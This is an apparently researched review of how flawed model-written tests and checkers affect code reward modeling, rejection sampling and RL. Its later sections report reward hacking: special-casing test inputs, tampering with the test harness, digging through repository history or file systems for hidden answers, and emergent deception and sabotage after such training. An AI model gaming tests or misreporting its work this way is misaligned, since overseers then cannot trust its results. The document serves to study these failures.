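In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models write up to 100 small test suites per problem. They chose whichever of 200 candidate programs passed the most suites. When GPT-4o wrote the tests, adding suites raised accuracy on HumanEval+ by 11 points for Llama 3 8B and 5 points for Llama 3 70B. Adding suites helped most on harder problems.

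The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter model, CodeRM-8B, to write tests. Using its tests to choose among Llama 3 8B's programs raised accuracy on HumanEval+ from 53.6% to 72.0%, compared with 65.3% for CodeT. The gains were much smaller on LiveCodeBench, where accuracy rose from 12.0% to 15.2% with CodeRM-8B and to 12.6% with CodeT. CodeRM-8B was trained on tests that Llama 3.1 70B wrote and the researchers checked against reference solutions, so it benefited from outside information that a model working only with its own tests doesn't have.

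More tests help if their errors are independent. Suppose each test has a 60% chance of favouring a correct program over a wrong one. A majority vote over 101 independent tests then picks the correct program 98% of the time. But if 60% of the tests contain the same misreading, a single test favours the correct program 40% of the time, and the vote picks it 2% of the time.

#### Replacing suspicious tests

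Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoSPlay*, use agreement between programs and tests to improve both, without training the model. The method starts with 16 programs and 16 tests. For each test input, the model predicts the output four times, and the method keeps the test only if at least three predictions agree. It then runs every program on every test and makes up to five rounds of changes:

1. It replaces programs that fail every test.
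2. It rewrites the test that the fewest programs pass, leaving aside tests that none pass.
3. It finds the test that the most programs pass, leaving aside tests that all pass, and has the model repair the programs that fail it.
4. It replaces tests that every program passes or that none do.

Across four sets of programming problems, the share of correct tests from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 14.6% to 78.3%. The accuracy of the program chosen from 16 candidates rose from 22.1% to 33.2%, partly because the repairs had also improved the candidates. Selection can improve even when the tests don't become more accurate. With CURE-14B, a model already trained to write code and tests, average test accuracy fell from 82.4% to 80.1%, while the accuracy of the chosen program rose from 41.8% to 46.2%.

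CoSPlay relies on correct programs passing more of the tests than wrong ones do. Hu and colleagues note that this fails if the first tests are too poor, because passing more of them then no longer indicates a better program. Replacing tests that no program passes is also risky. Such a test is often wrong, but it may be the only one that exposes a mistake that all the programs share. If every sample for task 11 makes B's mistake, they will all fail a test that catches it, and step 4 will replace that test.

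### A false statement that misleads both sides

Code and tests can also share an error because they start from the same misleading description. In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) added one false sentence to problem descriptions, such as a claim that a list is sorted, and left the hidden tests unchanged. Each model sampled 64 programs, and one was chosen using model-written tests. The accuracy of the chosen program fell by 4 to 14 points in all 11 combinations of model and benchmark. With the false sentence added, the system also chose a wrong program more often when a correct one was available.

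In one HumanEval problem, the program has to decide whether swapping numbers between two lists can make every number in the first list even. The model, told that the lists were sorted, wrote a program that assumed that all numbers after the first even number in the second list were also even. The generated tests contained no list that broke this pattern, so the program scored higher than a correct one.

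The share of tests with inputs that violated the false statement fell by 9.6 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 12.9 for a 14-billion one and 18.9 for a 32-billion one. Adding a true but irrelevant sentence had little effect. He and colleagues then removed the false sentence from only the test writer's prompt and kept the same programs. Selection errors became less common with all three test writers, so the tests had contributed to those errors.

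| Change to the selection method | Accuracy of the chosen program |
|---|---|
| None | 77.0% |
| More tests from the same test writer | 78.0% |
| More candidate programs | 76.7% |
| Newly generated, more robust programs | 77.7% |
| A prior based on where each program came from | 81.1% |
| A separate robustness check that ignores the false statement | 81.8% |
| More computation for the separate check | 82.4% |

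These results are for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HumanEval+, where the largest gain is about eight problems. The researchers used the tests to choose which program to return and did not train on the chosen programs. A training filter that used the same tests would let the same wrong programs through.

### Checkers that reject valid solutions

Model-written checks can also be too strict. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write checkers for 222 tasks. Each checker had to accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. The tasks go beyond unit tests, with 95 involving calls to software tools, 80 involving actions in a simulated environment, such as submitting a credit-card application, and 47 involving changes to code repositories.

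Depending on the model, the checkers accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid ones. On the repository tasks, they accepted 40.2% of valid solutions on average. In records for nine models, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to a task. These checkers also inflate the rejection rate for invalid solutions, because they reject all of those too.

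If such a checker were used to filter training data, it would remove the whole problem from the training set, while a checker that accepts only one kind of valid solution would make the set less varied.

The models tested their checkers before submitting them, but often with solutions that shared the checker's mistaken assumption. For an issue in the plotting library Matplotlib, two checkers by GPT-6 Astra rejected changes to a folder that the task allowed solutions to edit. Astra's test solutions changed files elsewhere, so they passed. Both checkers then rejected all four valid solutions in the benchmark. In other cases, the model submitted a checker that had not yet accepted a correct solution. Yin and colleagues selected these cases to explain known failures, so the cases don't show how common each cause is.

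### What makes a test source independent enough

A test source can be independent of one kind of error but not another. The Python interpreter rounds numbers reliably, but if the expected outputs come from running a model's program, they repeat any misreading of the task in that program. It is useful to ask, for each type of error, how often the tests repeat the program's mistakes.

One simple precaution is to write the tests without looking at the program. Chauhan and colleagues cite an experiment in which tests written after the code caught 14% of its faults, compared with 25% for independently written tests. Hiding the program isn't enough if the test writer works from a description generated from it. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *LLM-Based Test Generation*, that documentation generated from buggy code still carries information from that code. Hiding the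 program also doesn't help if the model misreads the problem the same way every time.

A different model may avoid that misreading, but models from different families also make some of the same errors. Reference solutions and tests written by people can supply information the model lacks. This information can also come indirectly, as when CodeRM-8B learned from tests checked against reference solutions.

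A trainer can measure shared errors on problems that already have trustworthy tests. The model writes its own tests for these problems, and the trainer runs them on wrong programs from the same model and from other sources. If the tests accept the model's own wrong programs more often, they may share its errors. Those programs may instead have subtler faults, so the trainer should also run a second model's tests on both groups. If those tests show no such gap, shared errors are the more likely explanation.

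Shared errors matter more on hard problems, because fewer samples are correct. If one sample in ten is correct and the tests accept every correct program, they must accept fewer than 0.6% of the incorrect ones for 95% of accepted programs to be correct. Even the original Qwen model, which supplied the better answer keys in the planting experiment, counted from zero on 5% to 34% of the "k-th smallest" tasks. Its keys would accept programs with that same error far more than 0.6% of the time.

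## How wrong verdicts affect the trained model

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a false positive adds a wrong program to the training set, and the model learns to imitate it along with the correct ones. A false negative usually removes only one correct program from the set. Tests that accept wrong programs should therefore harm the model more than tests that reject correct ones, as long as enough correct programs still pass.

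### How a cap can raise the share of wrong programs

Capping the number of programs kept per problem gives more weight to hard problems, where a pass is weaker evidence that a program is correct. Suppose a test suite passes every correct program and 5% of wrong ones, and the trainer keeps 10 passing programs from each of two problems.

| | Easy problem | Hard problem | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples that are correct | 50% | 1% | |
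| Programs kept | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Correct programs kept, on average | 9.5 | 1.7 | 11.2 |
| Wrong programs kept, on average | 0.5 | 8.3 | 8.8 |

About 44% of the programs in this training set are wrong, compared with 13% without the cap. Lowering the cap to two doesn't help, since both problems still reach it. Dropping the hard problem would cut the share of wrong programs to 5%, but the model would then not train on problems of that kind.

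Precision falls this steeply on real contest problems too. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) sampled ten programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for each of 1,253 problems and compared several test suites' verdicts with the official verdicts. With the tests from TACO, 96% of passing programs were correct at the easiest of four difficulty levels and 18% at the hardest. With the researchers' own tests, which include inputs designed to break slow or careless programs, the figures were 95% and 56%.

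### Direct tests with rejection sampling

In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much wrong programs in the training set hurt the trained model. They first trained Qwen3-4B lightly on 300 reference solutions to introductory APPS problems, after which it solved 20.4% of 470 held-out problems. They then built training sets of 1,300 of the model's own programs, keeping the problems and reference solutions the same and varying only the share of programs that passed all the tests. The table gives the average gain in pass@1 over 23 training runs.

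| Programs that pass all tests | Gain in points | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 | 100% |
| 87.5% | 6.32 | 86% |
| 75% | 5.37 | 73% |
| 50% | 3.59 | 49% |
| 25% | 1.89 | 26% |

The gain is almost exactly proportional to the share of passing programs, as if training on the failing ones had no effect. By this rule, the training set in the two-problem example would give a little over half the gain of a clean one. This estimate is rough because most of the wrong programs in the example come from the hard problem, while Zhou and colleagues replaced correct programs on problems that the clean set already covered.

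Two features of the experiment limit how far the rule applies. It counts a program as correct if it passes the APPS tests, which themselves accept many wrong programs. The harm also depends on how wrong the programs are. In another comparison, training on 1,300 programs that passed at least half but not all of their tests raised pass@1 by 2.11 points. Training on fully passing programs raised it by 5.15 points, and training on programs that only had to be valid Python and fail at least one test left it unchanged. Wrong programs that pass a good test suite may be nearly right, and so do less harm than the rule suggests.

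False negatives had almost no effect on the score in the same setting. Hiding three quarters of each problem's correct programs changed it by −0.03 points (95% interval −0.74 to +0.63), while making a quarter of the training set wrong lowered it by 1.58. This result holds only if enough correct programs remain to fill the training set, and it doesn't cover tests that reject every correct program for a problem.

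The quality of the tests also determined whether extra sampling helped. Going from 8 to 32 samples per problem added 1.62 points when programs had to pass every test, but made no measurable difference when they had to pass only half.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect with a different kind of check. They had a 14-billion-parameter model write complete video games and kept those that launched without errors. One round of training on these games raised the share of clean launches on unfamiliar types of game from 8.8% to 13.6%. When they repeated the round with a weaker check that accepted nearly everything, 54 of the 67 games in the training set were broken, and the trained model's share of clean launches was 8.6%.

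He and colleagues ran another direct test, with Qwen3-4B. They sampled five responses to each problem and selected 4,989 problems with at least one pass and one failure. From each problem, they put one passing response in one training set, one failing response in a second and one random response in a third. The three sets cover the same problems, so a difference in results can't come from problem difficulty, as it could in the OpenCodeReasoning experiment, where the failing solutions taught the model more but also came from harder problems.

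| Training data | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Passing responses | 36.0% | 60.0% |
| Random responses | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| Failing responses | 34.0% | 54.9% |

Training on passing responses gave better results than training on failing ones on both measures, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues. But the difference in pass@1 is only about two of the benchmark's 105 problems, and all three training sets lowered pass@1 below its starting value.

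### Random and persistent errors

Some wrong verdicts are random, such as when a program times out on an overloaded machine but might pass a minute later. Others are persistent, such as when program B passes the tests for task 11 every time the model writes it.

The difference between random and persistent test errors grows over several rounds. Suppose 1% of a model's programs for a problem are correct, and the tests accept all of these and 5% of the wrong ones. Suppose also that after each round the model writes programs in the same proportions as its training data. Random errors give every wrong program a 5% chance of passing each time it is tested, whereas with persistent errors the same 5% of wrong programs always pass and the rest never do.

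| Programs that are correct | Random errors | Persistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 1% |
| After round 1 | 17% | 17% |
| After round 2 | 80% | 17% |
| After round 3 | 99% | 17% |

Random errors slow the first round, but later rounds test new samples and remove most of the wrong programs that got through before. When errors are persistent, the model writes only programs that pass after the first round, so the tests reject nothing and the wrong programs stay in the data. Real models don't reproduce their training data this exactly, but the distinction between random and persistent errors still explains much of the disagreement between experiments on wrong verdicts. Nearly all of those experiments used reinforcement learning.

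### Random errors in reinforcement learning

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 MBPP problems and deliberately corrupted the test results. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up in training, they chose at random whether to reverse the results of all the programs sampled for it. With correct results, the model's average reward on 90 validation problems, mainly the share of tests passed, was 0.890. The average stayed within one percentage point of that when the probability of reversal was 20% or less, fell by 2.0 points at 30%, and fell much further at 40% and above.

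These estimates are imprecise. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the experiment does not show that this much noise is harmless.

Training survives so many reversals because GRPO's advantages depend only on comparisons within a group, so reversing all the verdicts only changes their signs. If $A$ is the correct advantage, the expected one is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A.$$

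At $p = 0.2$, the average update keeps its direction and 60% of its size, and at $p = 0.5$ it falls to zero. These figures are approximate in practice because GRPO implementations usually limit the size of each update.

Reversing the verdicts on individual programs did more harm than reversing those on whole groups. At a rate of 10%, Qwen3 8B ended at 0.863 with individual reversals, 0.883 with group reversals and 0.884 with correct verdicts, although this comparison rests on few runs. A group with one correct program and seven wrong ones shows why individual errors can matter more. With 10% of verdicts reversed individually, an average of 0.9 correct programs and 0.7 wrong ones pass, so almost half the passes reward a wrong program.

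#### The same errors in rejection sampling

Let $\tau$ be the chance that the tests accept a correct program, $f$ the chance that they accept a wrong one, and $c(\theta)$ the probability that the model writes a correct program. If the errors are random, the first step of rejection sampling has the expected gradient

$$\mathbb{E}\big[v\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = (\tau - f)\,\nabla_\theta\, c(\theta).$$

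This follows because training on a model's own unfiltered programs does not, on average, change the model in the first step. If each kind of error occurs at rate $p$, then $\tau - f = 1 - 2p$, the same factor as before.

Rejection sampling no longer resembles GRPO when the trainer keeps a fixed number of programs or trains on them several times. Suppose 10% of samples are correct and the verdicts for 20% of problems are reversed. Correct programs that pass then make up 8% of all samples, and wrong programs that pass make up 18%, so 69% of the accepted programs are wrong. GRPO would still keep 60% of its average signal, but rejection sampling would fill most of a fixed training set with wrong programs, and training on them repeatedly could teach the model their particular mistakes. The tolerance that Plesner and colleagues measured should therefore not be treated as a safe error rate for rejection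 sampling.

#### A threshold between learning and unlearning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether random errors only slow reinforcement learning or can also change its outcome. Their theory depends on the difference between the two acceptance rates, known as Youden's index:

$$J = \tau - f.$$

If $w$ is the probability that the model writes a wrong program, a simplified version of GRPO changes it at the rate

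$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(w)}\,w^2(1-w)^2,$$

where $\eta$ sets the learning speed and $\sigma(w)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so $J$ alone determines the direction. If the tests accept correct programs more often than wrong ones, wrong programs gradually disappear. If they accept both equally often, the model doesn't improve, and if they favour wrong programs, it gets worse. In experiments with Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks, accuracy on held-out problems also switched from rising to falling as $J$ crossed zero.

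Idealised rejection sampling has the same threshold, because each round multiplies the odds of a correct program by $\tau/f$. However, $J$ is a poor guide to the quality of the training data. In the two-problem example, the test suite has $J = 0.95$ out of a maximum of 1, but 83% of the programs it accepts for the hard problem are wrong.

The theory also describes training that continues indefinitely, but in a limited run, a model that learns more slowly ends with a lower score. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives Rad and colleagues' results at $J = 0.3$. The score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for correct verdicts. In another experiment in the survey, which used other models, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, so tolerance depends heavily on the model and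 the training settings.

### Persistent errors in existing tests

The experiment closest to ordinary practice used the errors already in MBPP's tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, published in July 2026, Zhang trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks using GRPO. Zhang based one version's rewards on the original tests and the other's on the extended tests, and trained each five times for 400 steps with otherwise identical settings.

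The extended tests then scored both versions on 292 held-out tasks. The model trained with the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower, and the upper 95% confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points. During training, though, its reward was 8.37 points higher than the other version's, so its training scores overstated its ability.

The gap is small partly because few of the rewarded programs were known to be wrong and training raised scores only slightly. Of the programs rewarded under the original tests, 8.8% failed the extended tests, and about 48% of those were verifiably wrong, which is about 4% of all rewarded programs. Training raised scores by 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+. If wrong programs reduced the gain in proportion to their share, as they did for Zhou and colleagues, the loss would be about 0.1 points, too small for this experiment to detect.

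Zhang also looked at whether the models were learning to produce more false positives. The share of false positives among rewarded programs stayed flat throughout training. The tests were selecting mistakes that the models already made before training. In nine of the 11 most persistent groups of errors, the untrained models' false positives gave the characteristic wrong output at least as often as the trained models' did. The share of false positives also didn't grow over 800 steps in separate runs with two other small models, although a moderate increase could have gone undetected in the runs with one of them.

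Rejection sampling trains the model on the programs that pass the tests, so selecting incorrect programs is enough to cause trouble. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive. For those problems, rejection sampling would add only incorrect programs to the training data.

#### A sudden drop with weak tests

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron*, saw much greater damage. They used reinforcement learning to train NVIDIA models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on contest problems, and normally kept only problems with strong tests. For comparison, they added problems from other collections whose tests let wrong solutions through, and accuracy on the evaluation problems suddenly fell partway through training.

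The researchers suspect that the model learned to ignore unusual cases or to write brute-force solutions that run too slowly. The weak training tests accepted such programs, but the stricter evaluation did not. The researchers also tried adding problems whose tests had rejected the official solution or could not be verified. In that run the model stopped improving early, perhaps because it had learned to avoid correct algorithms.

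These experiments are less controlled than Zhang's. Adding problems changes the tasks as well as the quality of the tests, so other differences in the new problems could have contributed to the drop. He et al. kept the problems the same. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on about 5,000 problems, using either the TACO tests or their own stronger ones. The model trained with the TACO tests scored 37.0% pass@1 and 57.1% pass@10, compared with 39.4% and 64.8% for the model trained with the stronger tests. The untrained model had scored 38.5% and 56.2%, so training with the weaker tests slightly lowered pass@1.

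#### Wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied persistent errors in mathematics. They checked the answer keys from earlier work, which had reported that a model could improve a great deal even when every key was wrong, and found that at least 16% of the keys were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had marked a right answer wrong because it was in a different format.

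When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained again with only wrong answer keys, it scored about 9 points lower than with correct ones and no better than a model rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. The drop grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. Given several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong keys solved fewer problems than it had before training.

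The wrong keys came from the model's own mistakes, so it could match them easily, and its average reward was 149% higher than with correct keys. A wrong key causes both kinds of error, because it rejects every correct answer and accepts a particular wrong one. For code, the closest parallel is a model-written test based on the same misreading of the task as the program. Rejection sampling with such a test would keep only wrong programs for that problem.

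Zhu and Kang found that ordinary human errors did similar damage in a coding task. They took 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for translating English questions into database queries, and corrected 62% of the reference queries. Across five models, training on the original queries gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

The number of wrong verdicts at the start of training doesn't determine how much they harm the model. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and built specific errors into an otherwise perfect checker. Moderate random errors delayed learning but led to similar final scores. Systematic false positives, where the checker accepts wrong answers that share some feature, had very different effects depending on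 the feature.

In one run, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin with that word but still did most of the arithmetic properly. In another run, the checker accepted any answer containing "python". The model began writing Python-like code and making up a number as the code's output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct checker.

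Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity called conditional advantage. For a pattern $t$, it is the average correct advantage of the outputs that contain it:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of outputs with the pattern and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that a perfect checker would give. It is negative if outputs with the pattern are worse than average. Accuracy collapsed when such a pattern was already common before training. Common patterns with a positive value led to a plateau instead. Rare patterns with a negative value mostly faded away before the model could learn to use them.

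A checker with fewer errors can do more harm. When the checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low, training reached a plateau. When it accepted errors in only one direction, it made fewer mistakes at first, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo3-7B. This may be because the rewards kept pushing their answers in that direction.

Systematic false negatives were easier to overcome. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic after a delay. But a model can't work around a checker that rejects every answer in a subject, because no answer earns a reward.

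Rejection sampling could amplify systematic false positives in a similar way over several rounds. Suppose 5% of a model's programs contain a pattern that the tests always accept, and 20% of the others are correct. The pattern then appears in 21% of the accepted programs. If the model reproduced that set exactly, the share would stay at 21%, since every program would pass. But a pattern may be easier to copy than a correct solution. If 21% of the next samples contain the pattern and only 25% of the others are correct, its share of the accepted programs rises to 51%. If 51% of the following round's samples contain it and 30% of the others are correct, its share reaches 78%. Restarting from the base model doesn't prevent this, because the training data still comes from the latest model.

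### Why the results differ

Gupta and Joshi attribute most of the disagreement to the type of error. Random errors mostly slow learning, errors that the model can learn to trigger can stop or reverse it, and other persistent errors tend to have limited or gradual effects. This explains why Plesner and colleagues, who redrew the errors each time, got different results from Zhu and Kang, whose wrong answer keys never changed.

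Zhang studied persistent errors in existing tests, as did Chen and colleagues, so the type of error does not fully explain why their results disagree. Zhang trained a small model on short exercises and limited responses to 640 tokens. Chen and colleagues trained much larger models on contest problems, with response limits of at least 24,000 tokens. A contest problem gives a model more ways to write a program that passes weak tests but should fail, such as a solution that is correct but too slow. Longer training also gives the model more time to find them. Zhang's 800-step runs suggest that doubling the length of training is not enough on its own, at least for small models on MBPP. No comparable experiment varies model size or task difficulty alone, so how much each contributes remains uncertain.

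The training method matters as well. False negatives barely affected rejection sampling in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, which kept the number of training programs fixed. They also compared the two kinds of error under GRPO at the same value of $J$. The run with false negatives produced larger updates than the run with false positives, and those updates pushed the model away from programs that had actually passed. But Rad and colleagues' runs ended with lower scores when false positives dominated. Larger updates don't necessarily cause more damage by the end of training, so it is still unclear which error is worse for GRPO. For rejection sampling, the direct evidence suggests that false positives are worse.

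A trainer can often find the worst test suites before training. Zhang drew 16 samples per task from the untrained model and measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. This share predicted where false positives would earn rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the 18 worst of the 250 test suites would have removed about half of the false positives. Some of those repairs would have been to the extended tests, which had rejected correct programs.

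## Programs that pass without solving the problem

A wrong program can pass because the tests miss an ordinary bug, or because it produces the expected outputs without solving the problem. Program B for task 11 has an ordinary bug, and it still gives the right answer on many strings outside the tests. A program could also pass by storing the three test strings with their expected outputs and looking up the answer, but it would fail on almost any other string. Passing this way is test exploitation, which many papers call reward hacking.

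Besides special-casing the tested inputs, a model can find an existing answer in its environment, such as in a repository's history or on the internet. It can also interfere with the tests or the software that reports their results. Agents have the most opportunities to do these things because they run commands and read files while they work. A model that only writes a function can't search for an answer, but its program can still interfere with the test run.

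*The Verification Horizon* treats exploitation, in which an agent uses leaked information, as a special kind of false positive, distinct from those caused by gaps in the tests. However, a copied fix is usually correct code, so even perfect tests would accept it. It is still a poor training example because the model learns to look for the answer instead of working it out.

Programs that exploit the tests often leave traces of it in their code, while programs with ordinary mistakes look like normal attempts at the problem. Zhang found 55 distinct wrong programs in the largest group of false positives from the MBPP experiment, and no signs of exploitation.

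### How selection favours exploits

An honest mistake usually passes the tests for only one problem, but the same exploit can pass them for many. Suppose 1% of a model's samples use an exploit that always passes.

| Other samples that pass | Exploits among the accepted programs |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0% | 100% |

If a share $p$ of the samples that aren't exploits pass the tests, keeping only passing programs multiplies the odds of an exploit by $1/p$. Exploits therefore gain most on hard problems, where $p$ is small, and a cap on programs per problem gives those problems more weight. If 1% of samples are exploits, then 64 samples for a problem the model can't solve have a 47% chance of including at least one program that passes, and any that pass are exploits. Fine-tuning on them makes the exploit more common in the next round, possibly on other problems too.

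This calculation assumes that exploits pass more often than honest attempts, which isn't always true. *The Verification Horizon*, a paper from the Qwen team, reports a review of a model's runs on repository tasks that recorded behaviour that could lead to an undeserved pass. The team had already removed later changes from the repositories' histories and cut off network access where tasks didn't need it. The last column below is calculated from the other two and shows what a filter that keeps every passing run would have selected.

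| Behaviour | Share of all runs | Pass rate | Share of passing runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 60.0% | 100% |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% | 25.8% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% | 19.9% |
| Tampering with the test harness | 8.3% | 41.5% | 5.7% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% | 7.2% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% | 5.2% |

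Selection would have made only the last two behaviours more common, and only slightly, but a quarter of the accepted runs would still have involved overfitting to visible tests. The pass rates also mix easy and hard tasks. If agents use a shortcut mainly on tasks they would otherwise fail, it can raise the pass rate on each of those tasks even though runs that use it pass less often than the average run.

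### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Rejection sampling probably amplifies exploits more slowly than reinforcement learning does. Most published rejection sampling methods run only a few rounds, so an exploit has few chances to spread, whereas reinforcement learning can draw new samples after each of hundreds of updates.

Suppose only one of eight samples passes, and it does so by exploiting the tests. By Bay and Yearick's formula, the GRPO update for that problem is about 2.6 times as large as the first step of uncapped rejection sampling. The GRPO update also pushes the model away from the seven genuine attempts that failed.

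No published experiment appears to compare the two methods directly by training the same model on the same exploitable tests. The closest evidence is an experiment Zhang cites, in which a model learned to get inflated scores from a language-model judge. Picking the best of several samples, without any training, reproduced the inflation. Selection alone can therefore favour outputs that fool the judge, though this experiment used neither unit tests nor repeated fine-tuning.

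Both methods can reinforce only exploits that the model samples. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, however, a model became more likely to exploit tests even though its training set contained no exploits.

### Learning to exploit from honest programs

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The prompt for each coding problem included test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by special-casing that input. When the researchers also instructed the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, 28% of its programs were exploits.

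The researchers drew ten samples per problem to find honest programs. A language model first checked the samples for exploits, and the researchers then removed two or three that it had missed, which left 146 examples. They deleted the instruction from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on these examples. On new problems of the same kind, the model exploited the tests significantly more often than before training. When they left the instruction in the training prompts, exploitation became less common.

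The likely explanation is the reasoning the model wrote before each program. The model mentioned the tests in half of the honest examples, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In one example, it considered working around the wrong expected outputs but then wrote a correct program that returned the smallest of three numbers. Fine-tuning on such responses teaches the model to think about getting past the tests without being told to.

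The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's examples. Exploitation rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often exploited tests before this training. In every model, deleting the instruction led to more exploitation than keeping it, so the effect can't depend entirely on hidden patterns that only GPT-4o-mini would pick up from its own output.

Some readers of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* suspected that its filter had missed exploits. The researchers answered that they had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, which needed no judge. Another reader commented that the filter itself makes training differ from evaluation, where exploits remain possible. The researchers had not yet tested whether the reasoning causes the effect by training on the programs without it. They studied only one kind of task, and they think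 this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models exploit tests today.

The experiment is still relevant to rejection sampling, because trainers sometimes sample with one prompt and fine-tune with another. Zheng and colleagues, for example, removed their reasoning prompts before fine-tuning. Removing a prompt could be risky if it stresses passing the tests. An ordinary test filter would also have done much worse than the researchers' filter, because only exploits could pass the experiment's incorrect tests.

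### Misbehaviour beyond coding

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) reports that learning to exploit coding tests can lead to misbehaviour elsewhere. The models first learned about certain exploits, either from the prompt or by training on invented documents that described them, and then underwent reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. Models that used the exploits during this stage then misbehaved on unrelated tests, including deception and sabotage-like actions in some conditions.

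Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to reproduce this with public models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on CodeContests problems and left three exploits open: one made every comparison succeed, one ended the run before the tests checked anything, and one changed the reported result. When the prompt described the exploits and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to use them under most training settings.

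Misbehaviour beyond the exploits was less consistent. The most misaligned models in this setting had average misbehaviour rates of 4.0% to 6.4% across several tests. When two of the models learned about the exploits from about 70,000 invented documents instead, the rates were 5.7% to 12.8%. Much of the increase came from one test in which the model could frame a colleague, where the highest rate was 65%.

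Exploitation may not explain all of this. Training on the documents alone raised the average rate in two of the four models, although MacDiarmid and colleagues saw no such rise. A 7-billion-parameter control model, trained with the exploits disabled, also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model learned to exploit tests and sometimes found new exploits in unfamiliar environments, but it did not become broadly misaligned.

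All these experiments used reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* also describes an earlier result with supervised fine-tuning, which is closer to rejection sampling. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on insecure code, and the models then gave malicious advice and asserted that humans should be enslaved. It is unclear how far this result applies to rejection sampling, where the training set would usually mix exploits with many programs that solve the problem.

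### How often models cheat in late 2026

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested leading models on unseen coding problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find them. The models searched the repository's history, then its underlying storage, and then the whole file system for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. They made most of these attempts on the hardest problems, where rejection sampling also favours exploits most. Gui argues that models learned this behaviour in training environments that leaked answers.

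The security company Gray Swan published a more favourable result in early December. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026). Other recent models cheated much more often, including Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6% and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8% (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026).

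The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Gui reports whether models *tried* to recover an answer, which they did mostly on problems they found very hard. Gray Swan averages over ordinary tasks and counts actions such as tampering with the scorer or deleting files that another team needs. A model that tries to recover an answer in 1% of runs will almost certainly do so at least once in 500 runs, but its average will still be very low.

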